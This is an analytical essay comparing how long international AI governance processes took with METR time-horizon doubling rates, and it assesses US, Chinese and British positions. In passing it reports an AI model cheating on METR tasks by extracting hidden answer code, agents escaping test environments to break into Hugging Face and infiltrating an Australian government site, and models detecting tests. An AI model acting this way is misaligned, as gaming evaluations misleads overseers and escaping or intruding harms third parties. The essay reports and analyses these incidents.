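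Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its successes, works best when a computer can check whether the model succeeded. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. METR's original task suite and most benchmarks in Epoch's index also need answers that are easy to score, so they tend to measure the skills that companies find easiest to train.

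METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

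Epoch found something similar when it tested six models on its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six, which included the top two models on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Critics see this as a reason to distrust the whole chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those horizons directly, so the ratios partly reflect the extrapolation. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and METR found from the start that agents struggle more with messy tasks.

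A shorter time horizon on messy work would matter less if it grew at the same speed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in fields beyond software, starting from very different levels. If messy work follows the same pattern, the chart overstates what AI can do today but is roughly right about the pace, and the delay before AI can do such work is months or a few years. Naam disputes this because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle the question, but they are enough to make the 129-day doubling time an unreliable measure of how quickly AI is becoming useful in ordinary jobs.

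### Danger and unreleased models

Neither measure shows how dangerous a model is. METR's suite contains cybersecurity tasks, so a longer time horizon suggests that a model has become better at finding flaws in software. But it is very little evidence of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is the capability OpenAI's "High" threshold covers. How much harm a model does also depends on its safeguards, who can use it and how it tends to behave without exact instructions. A new release could therefore be safer than the previous one despite having double the time horizon, or more dangerous with no increase in it.

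Both measures also omit models that the public cannot use, and METR's omits many public models too. By August 2026, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks and METR has few staff, so a flat stretch on its chart may only mean that it had not had time to evaluate newer models. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

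The models that companies keep to themselves are a bigger gap in the public figures. In early November 2026, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about when quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the start-up's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. Earlier that month, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. The public figures for any date are therefore a minimum, and outsiders cannot tell how far the best internal models exceeded them.

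## The elapsed times measured in capability doublings

Dividing the days a process took by the doubling time gives the number of times the frontier time horizon should have doubled in the meantime:

$$\text{doublings} = \frac{\text{elapsed days}}{\text{doubling time}}, \qquad \text{growth factor} = 2^{\text{doublings}}$$

Governments adopted the UN's Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 and opened the first Global Dialogue 652 days later, on 6 July 2026. Metavert reports that METR's current doubling time for the time horizon of models released since 2023 is 129 days. At that rate, 652 days is 5.05 doublings, or about a 33-fold increase. If the best model had a time horizon of 20 minutes at adoption, the trend would put it at about 11 hours when the Dialogue opened.

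Because doublings add up, they can also be counted separately for each stage. Governments and UN officials took 3.9 doublings to agree on the scientific panel's terms and fill its seats. The panel then took 1.1 doublings to write its preliminary report.

The table repeats the calculation for the other processes, using doubling times of 129 and 212 days, with growth factors in brackets. An asterisk marks a process that ended, or is still running, after the trend passed the longest tasks METR can measure reliably.

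| Process | Days | Doublings at 129 days | Doublings at 212 days | Legal force of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit announcement to Bletchley Declaration | 147 | 1.1 (×2.2) | 0.7 (×1.6) | None |
| Seoul statement to institute network's mission statement | 184 | 1.4 (×2.7) | 0.9 (×1.8) | None |
| Seoul company commitments to their due date in Paris | 265 | 2.1 (×4.2) | 1.3 (×2.4) | None |
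| Bletchley mandate to first full International AI Safety Report | 454 | 3.5 (×11) | 2.1 (×4.4) | None |
| Network's mission statement to best-practice document* | 610 | 4.7 (×27) | 2.9 (×7.3) | None |
| Global Digital Compact to first Global Dialogue* | 652 | 5.1 (×33) | 3.1 (×8.4) | Inside the UN only |
| Framework Convention, opening for signature to 5 December 2026* | 821 | 6.4 (×82) | 3.9 (×15) | Will bind states that ratify; not yet in force |

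The figure for the Framework Convention is still growing. The treaty had been open for signature for 4.8 doublings when the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By 23 October 2026 it had been open for 778 days, or 6.0 doublings, and six weeks later the figure had reached 6.4. The treaty can enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, after 7.3 doublings.

The figure for the company commitments counts time only up to the deadline, so it understates the delay for companies that missed it. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework 478 days after the deadline, which adds another 3.7 doublings.

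### How far the results depend on the doubling time

A doubling time of 212 days is about seven months, the figure METR's chart is known for. It is one day longer than the top of the range, 129 to 211 days, that METR (2026) gave for models since 2023 on its original tasks.

At this slower rate, the 652-day UN process lasted 3.1 doublings instead of 5.1, which lowers the growth factor over that period from 33 to about 8. At the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024, the process lasted 7.3 doublings, a growth factor of about 160.

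Uncertainty about how long people take to complete METR's tasks matters much less. If the doubling time shifted by 10% in either direction, more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the analysis, the UN process would span between 4.6 and 5.6 doublings.

Whether the doubling time is 129 or 212 days, every process that took 265 days or longer lasted at least one doubling, and the UN process and the treaty each lasted at least three. Governments set up the institute network in 184 days, which is less than one doubling at the slower rate, so the frontier may not have doubled in that time. Any claim that AI improved thirtyfold while the UN set up its Dialogue should include the doubling time it assumes.

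The processes also keep the same ranking, but only because every figure is divided by the same number. The UN process took three and a half times as long as the launch of the network, in both days and doublings. Growth factors are a poor way to compare the two because the result depends on the assumed doubling time. The UN's factor is twelve times the network's if capability doubles every 129 days, but less than five times if it doubles every 212.

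For software tasks, a doubling time of 212 days is too long to fit the years since 2023. Starting from GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes, it would put the best model's horizon at just under two hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. METR measured twelve hours, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

A slower rate may be more accurate for other kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

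### Two rates for the treaty

The joint table counts the Framework Convention only from its opening for signature. On 17 May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, ministers had already agreed to examine the idea. No single doubling time fits all the years since then.

METR's 196-day figure also covers the years after GPT-4, but comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 isolates the early period. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data, gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2.4 seconds and GPT-4 one of 5.4 minutes. That is a 135-fold increase, or 7.1 doublings, in 1,489 days: one every 210 days. (GPT-4 scores 3.5 minutes on METR's newer tasks, but METR did not retest GPT-2 on those, because it would have had to make significant changes to the software through which models use tools.)

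A doubling time of 212 days is a good approximation for the years before GPT-4, and 129 days for the years after it. At those rates, capability doubled 6.6 times in the 1,397 days from the Helsinki meeting to GPT-4 and 10.6 times in the 1,362 days from then until 5 December 2026, or about 17 times in total. Most of the growth in capability therefore came after GPT-4, which was released halfway through the treaty's history.

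A doubling time of 129 days throughout would give 21 doublings and imply that the best model of May 2019 had a horizon of less than a fifth of a second, under a tenth of GPT-2's. Using 212 days throughout would give 13 doublings, but that rate is too slow to explain Opus 4.6's horizon.

### Checking the trend against real models

A fitted trend is an average and can be wrong for any particular stretch of months. METR's measurements of four models on its newer tasks show how far growth departed from the trend.

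| From | To | Days | Doublings expected at 129 days | Doublings measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 426 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 287 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,059 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The trend nearly matches growth over the whole period, but it overstates growth before May 2024 and understates it afterwards. From March 2023 to May 2024 the horizon barely changed. On METR's original tasks, *AI Doubling Rate* lists five models released between March 2023 and April 2024, with horizons of 5.4 to 8.5 minutes. Even the most favourable values within the wide confidence intervals, 1.6 minutes for GPT-4 and 10 minutes for GPT-4o, give only 2.6 doublings, compared with 3.3 on the trend. After GPT-4o the horizon doubled about every 88 days until Opus 4.6.

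Choosing the best public model on a given day involves some judgement, especially in 2026, but the likely candidates are these:

| Process | Best public model at the start | Best public model at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | GPT-4 (3.5 min) | GPT-4 (3.5 min) |
| Institute network | GPT-4o (5 min) | o1-preview (under 1 h) |
| Company commitments | GPT-4o (5 min) | o1 (under 1 h) |
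| First full scientific report | GPT-4 (3.5 min) | o1 (under 1 h) |
| Best-practice document | o1-preview (under 1 h) | GPT-5.6 Sol (no reliable figure) |
| Compact to Global Dialogue | o1-preview (under 1 h) | GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 (no figure) |
| Framework Convention | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (under 1 h) | Claude Fable 5.2 (no figure) |

The one-hour limit comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached that level in February 2025. For July 2026, the table leaves out Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US Commerce Department had ordered suspended in June.

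GPT-4 was the best public model both when Sunak announced the summit and when governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The actual number of doublings in that period was therefore zero, compared with 1.1 estimated from the trend.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 26 days after the scientific report, with a horizon 4.1 doublings above GPT-4's, close to the trend's 3.7 for that date. Nearly all of this growth came after May 2024, by which time Bengio's team had published the report's interim version.

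The trend probably gives too few doublings for the period of the company commitments. The horizon grew by 3.6 doublings between GPT-4o, released eight days before the companies made their promises, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two weeks after the promises fell due. But those doublings may have been easy, because much of the growth between Seoul and Paris fell in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. His fit was better than METR's at predicting results it wasn't fitted to, so his finding deserves some weight. During the UN process, by contrast, the frontier moved from minutes to many hours.

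The treaty's two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, can be compared only on another scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 44 points higher, which is more than twice GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Where the trend runs past what METR can measure

Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of twelve hours in early February 2026. With a doubling time of 129 days, the frontier would have passed 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure reliably, around the end of March. The last part of the growth given for the best-practice document, the Global Dialogue and the treaty is therefore extrapolated.

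GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, three days after the Global Dialogue opened. OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. METR (2026) had tested the model in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

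The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts. Its standard rule counts them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, nearly as many as the trend implies for the duration of the whole UN process.

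METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. It reached a similar view of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not find an upper limit to its abilities, and concluded that the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. These judgements are sensible but partly circular, because a model assessed with the help of the trend cannot be independent evidence that the trend continued.

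The longer tasks in METR's November update help a little in determining the doubling time. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 to the date of the update gives 56 hours if the doubling time is 129 days, and 31 hours if it is 212 days. The working week, roughly 40 hours, reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra falls between the two. But the human times behind this figure are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, so it is not enough to determine which rate is right for 2026. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the title of their update, which says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

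### Speed and obligation

The joint table seems to show a simple trade-off between speed and legal force. Governments produced a declaration in 147 days and a network in 184, neither of them binding. The Framework Convention, the only outcome that would bind states under international law, has been open for signature for 821 days and is still not in force.

Differences in legal force cannot explain why six of the seven outcomes took anywhere from 147 to 652 days, because none of those six creates legal duties for states or companies. The elapsed times also cover different stages of negotiation. The Bletchley figure ends with an agreed text, while the treaty's figure starts after governments had already agreed on one.

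It is fairer to compare only the time it took to agree on a text. The Bletchley Declaration took 147 days (1.1 doublings), the network's mission statement took 184 days (1.4), the UN resolution on the panel and the Dialogue took 338 days from the Compact (2.6), and the treaty took 774 days from its first negotiating meeting (5.0). For the months before GPT-4, the conversion uses the slower doubling rate.

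The treaty is again the slowest. The number of governments doesn't explain this, because the Council of Europe's 46 members, 11 other states and the EU took more than twice as long to agree as the UN's 193 members. This is the best evidence in the record that governments need longer to agree on a binding text.

With only one binding case since 2023, nobody can work out how many days, or doublings, a legal duty adds. Part of the delay may come from how the Council of Europe works, since its cybercrime treaty was slow too, taking 1,738 days from mandate to agreed text. The AI treaty is also much longer and more detailed than a summit declaration, and even a non-binding text of that length would have taken time to negotiate.

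Binding action can also be very fast. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release, well under a tenth of a doubling. It already had the legal power and did not need any other government's consent. Most of the treaty's delay comes from getting many states to accept a new duty.

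## Whether the gap shows that international governance is too slow

Officials worried that governments were too slow before the first summit had even opened. In the United Kingdom's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, warned that "global regulation is falling behind current advances". The usual argument for this view goes as follows:

1. The capabilities of frontier AI grow exponentially.
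2. International agreements take years.
3. The risks of AI grow with its capabilities.
4. Rules will therefore arrive after they are needed.

The premises are roughly true, but they do not establish the conclusion. Rules that take years to make can still be in time if governments start early enough or the danger is far enough away.

### How well the premises hold up

METR's data support exponential growth for software tasks, where the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. There is much less evidence of such growth for messy work that a computer cannot score.

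Treaties take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI capabilities, which improve from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. But governments can agree on smaller measures quickly. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel puts no duties on developers, which is probably one reason it was easy to agree on.

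The link between capability and risk became less speculative in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. GPT-4 could hardly have sustained this, because it soon went wrong in long tasks.

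Still, risk does not rise in proportion to the time horizon. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, told the UN Security Council that his company had also used AI to defend itself. According to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), it relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. More capable AI helped both attackers and defenders, and safeguards hindered the defenders. Nobody has measured how much risk a doubling of the time horizon adds.

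The July incident also happened during testing. The Framework Convention mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it might not have covered the agents even if it had been in force.

### How early governments would have to start

Suppose that a rule becomes necessary when models reach a particular time horizon. Governments finish in time if

$$\text{negotiating days} \le \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{horizon at which the rule is needed}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

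The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the AI treaty 774 days after its negotiators first met. If governments began a similar negotiation now, with the best models able to complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubled every 129 days, it would reach 64 weeks by the time they finished. With a doubling time of 212 days, it would reach about 13 weeks. In either case, the resulting rule would be in time only if it was not needed before models reached that level, and ratification would delay it further.

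Nobody knows which horizon to put into the formula, and danger also depends on many other factors. By OpenAI's own standard, however, some dangerous capabilities have already arrived, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed the safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If governments started work on a treaty on those risks today, it would be late for OpenAI's models but could still be in time for developers that are further behind.

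Starting early does not guarantee that a treaty will address frontier AI either. The Council of Europe's ministers took up AI in 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT, but the resulting treaty has no special duties for the most capable models. For most of the time they worked on it, its drafters had little idea what those models would be able to do.

### Attempts to measure the lag

The elapsed times in this comparison start when somebody publicly asks for an outcome or orders the work. A better measure of lag would start when the problem appears. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) proposes such a measure, "governance latency", the delay between when a structural problem emerges and when institutions can respond effectively. The paper leaves measuring this delay to future research.

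*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay into separately measurable parts, including reporting latency, institutional response time and the time it takes to adjust how gains and losses are distributed. It has no measurements yet either, but an incident in Australia illustrates reporting latency. Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government website in June 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 23 September, at least 85 days later. About two thirds of a doubling time had passed before the public could begin to ask for a response, and the joint table of elapsed times would not include that delay.

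*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) measures how long American legislation took to go from proposal to enactment. One section of a law against human trafficking, which deals partly with changes to government systems, took 435 days. The paper compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a new version number doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress and the trafficking law was not an attempt to regulate frontier models.

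*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi survey on European AI policy, in which researchers questioned a panel of experts over several rounds. Most respondents thought AI would outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade. They considered robust global treaties or governance bodies by 2030 highly desirable but much less likely. The survey shows that the "too slow" view is common among specialists, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

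None of these papers measures how long international agreements on frontier AI lag behind the problems they address. Measuring this would be hard because researchers would first have to agree on when each problem began.

### Objections to the comparison

Days and capability doublings measure different things, so dividing one by the other can give a meaningless result. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate in 2026 mentioned AI, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The number of speeches mentioning AI therefore doubled about every ten months, but that doesn't mean governments' attention is growing at less than half the speed of AI.

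The objection defeats any claim that governance is "33 times too slow", but the figures still have a more modest use. A government that begins a two-year negotiation needs to know what models will probably be able to do when it ends, and it can use the doubling time to make a rough estimate.

Another objection is that good principles do not need rewriting for every model. A duty to report serious incidents would have made sense in 2023 and still does. Technical thresholds become outdated much faster, and those based on the computing power used in training may already be losing their value.

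This is a good reason to write principles into treaties and leave the numbers to a body that can change them. But it does not justify the delay, because even a principle that never goes out of date has no effect until it binds somebody. Someone also has to apply the principle to new models, and many governments have nobody who can test them.

Countries may be able to govern frontier AI through national law instead. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 that month. No summit, network or UN body has ever taken a model offline.

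The example is strong evidence that governments can act as fast as AI advances when they have the legal power. But the suspension worked because the developer was American. Australia could not have done the same to OpenAI's agents, and the United States cannot suspend a Chinese model whose weights people have already downloaded. Users in other countries also had no say in the suspension or when it ended.

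The best defence of slow procedures is that they give more people a say. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Russia's representative wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua. If a few rich countries wrote the rules in a hurry, the countries they left out would probably resist them.

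But slow procedures have not reliably won the consent of the United States, which matters most for frontier AI. The Council of Europe's negotiators loosened their treaty partly to keep the United States involved, and it has signed the treaty but not ratified it. At the UN, 193 countries accepted the scientific panel's terms without a vote, and the United States then voted against appointing the panel's members. Including more countries is worthwhile in itself, but more time does not seem to have made the American government more willing to agree.

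### Why the outcomes took as long as they did

Governments were not trying to restrain AI development, so most of them had little reason to hurry. Quartz reported from Bletchley that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. That same week, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, called for immediate action and announced an institute to draw up testing standards. Ministers in Seoul came closest to a goal of restraint when they promised to work on shared thresholds, but they never assigned the work to anyone.

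The effect of the change of government in Washington on American policy is equally well documented. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The Stimson Center, a US think tank, noticed the same change of tone in a Security Council debate, where the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

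How much American policy under Donald Trump has delayed any process is conjecture. The Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty eight months before he returned to office. The treaty now needs at least two more ratifications from the Council's member states, and American policy does not stop Norway or Switzerland from ratifying it.

Rivalry with China has shaped American policy too. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a US government web page, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. But rivalry is a poor explanation for the differences in speed. China took no part in negotiating either the Framework Convention or the institute network's mission statement, yet the Convention was the slowest of the outcomes and the network was one of the fastest. Rivalry more plausibly explains why nobody attempted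 some agreements, such as a joint limit on the most capable models. This is a guess, because agreements that nobody proposed leave no record of the reasons.

Some officials also think shared rules slow growth. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a focus on safety and speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". His point about incumbents deserves an answer, because a large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a start-up can. Concern about growth explains American opposition since 2025, but not why the Council of Europe spent years on its treaty under a friendlier American administration.

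The best-documented causes of delay in individual processes are mundane and don't show that anyone was trying to obstruct them. At the UN, governments spent months disagreeing about who would choose the panel. Switzerland wants to change its own law before it ratifies the treaty.

### The American position in 2026

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local, and complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades. He still wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

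The administration repeated this position throughout the year. On 25 June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026). On 22 September, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

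The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

Two days after that, the White House announced the incident channel with China. The American objection is therefore to global bodies, not to every agreement with a rival. The two governments described their planned dialogue differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement as announcing a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", to meet by November, and the Chinese one as announcing a dialogue on AI, to meet in November.

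### China's proposals

China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. China's other main proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to base in Shanghai.

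China regulates AI more heavily at home than the United States does. Reuters mentions China's rules on algorithms and training data and its requirement to label AI-generated content.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's diplomacy as a threat to American influence. That diplomacy may be both a bid for influence and a sincere proposal. Nobody has tested whether China would accept limits on its own developers. China risks little by supporting UN oversight as long as the United States is certain to oppose it. When METR last checked the Seoul commitments, in December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework.

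### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most ambitious proposal by any of the three governments on 30 November 2026. He told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on a core principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham fears a tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

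- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could carry out the parts on incidents and independent checks with existing methods, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI does what people want. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, Britain's AI Security Institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

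The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the members agree on the Compact by the end of 2027, agreement will have taken up to 396 days from Burnham's call, or about three doublings at the 129-day rate. Britain has so far reached one of the five milestones, a public call.

The G20 works by consensus, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Judging by Kratsios's speeches, the current US administration seems unlikely to accept a compact that looks like global governance. A narrower text on incidents would have a better chance, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed to discuss them.

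Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The EU and California legislated without waiting for an international agreement. Britain's approach is risky because international agreement is slower and less certain than a domestic law, and if the Compact fails, Britain will have lost time it could have spent on a law that needed nobody else's consent.

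### Scientists and campaigners who want red lines

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs the UN's scientific panel with Ressa. The signatories want governments to agree to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce the bans. Examples they have discussed include AI systems copying themselves without permission and AI commanding nuclear weapons.

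The signatories gave governments until the end of 2026, or 465 days, to agree on red lines for frontier AI. The UN needed 508 days to agree on the panel's terms and fill its seats. As of 5 December 2026, with 26 days left, governments had not agreed on any binding red lines. The deadline was never realistic at the pace of earlier processes, but the signatories' point was that governments should move faster than that.

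Red lines ban certain behaviour, so unlike other rules they do not become obsolete when a better model comes out, but they are harder to enforce. Inspectors would need a way to establish that a model cannot copy itself, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Other proposals go further or are more specific. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* calls for the ban named in its title. Bengio asked the Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying "The race is not a law of nature." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. His list is close to the work that ministers promised in Seoul two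 years earlier.

### Why the record says little about an emergency

The processes since 2023 show how long governments take to write declarations, found institutions and negotiate a general treaty when no disaster is forcing them to decide. None of these processes was an attempt to halt or cap frontier AI development quickly, so the time they took is a poor guide to how fast governments would respond to an emergency.

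Past emergencies offer evidence both for and against the view that international governance is too slow. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that analyse policy, treats Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and the World Health Organization's late declaration of an Ebola emergency as cases of institutions adapting more slowly than the danger. Soviet officials admitted the Chernobyl accident late, but governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, 153 days after the explosion. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, and it entered into force 184 days after the explosion. The institute network's ten friendly members also took 184 days to produce a non-binding mission statement.

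The nuclear treaty was an easy case in some respects. It required states to report accidents but did not limit their reactors, and only three states had to consent for it to enter into force. A cap on frontier AI would require the leading companies and their home governments to give up far more, and they would want proof that their rivals were complying. The talks on autonomous weapons, where governments are discussing real limits, are the slowest of the processes. This suggests that restraint is harder to agree on than reporting, though those talks have also had no emergency to prompt agreement.

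The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test for governments. Within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel had published a brief on it and the Security Council had met, and the incident channel followed that same week. This was fast compared with the previous three years, but nobody agreed to restrain anything. The incidents were alarming but not catastrophic, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to something much worse.

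Preparation probably matters more than average speed. Before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents, which negotiators could build on after the disaster. The institute network's testing methods might serve the same purpose for an agreement on frontier AI. But such an agreement would need China's consent, and China has had no part in writing those methods.
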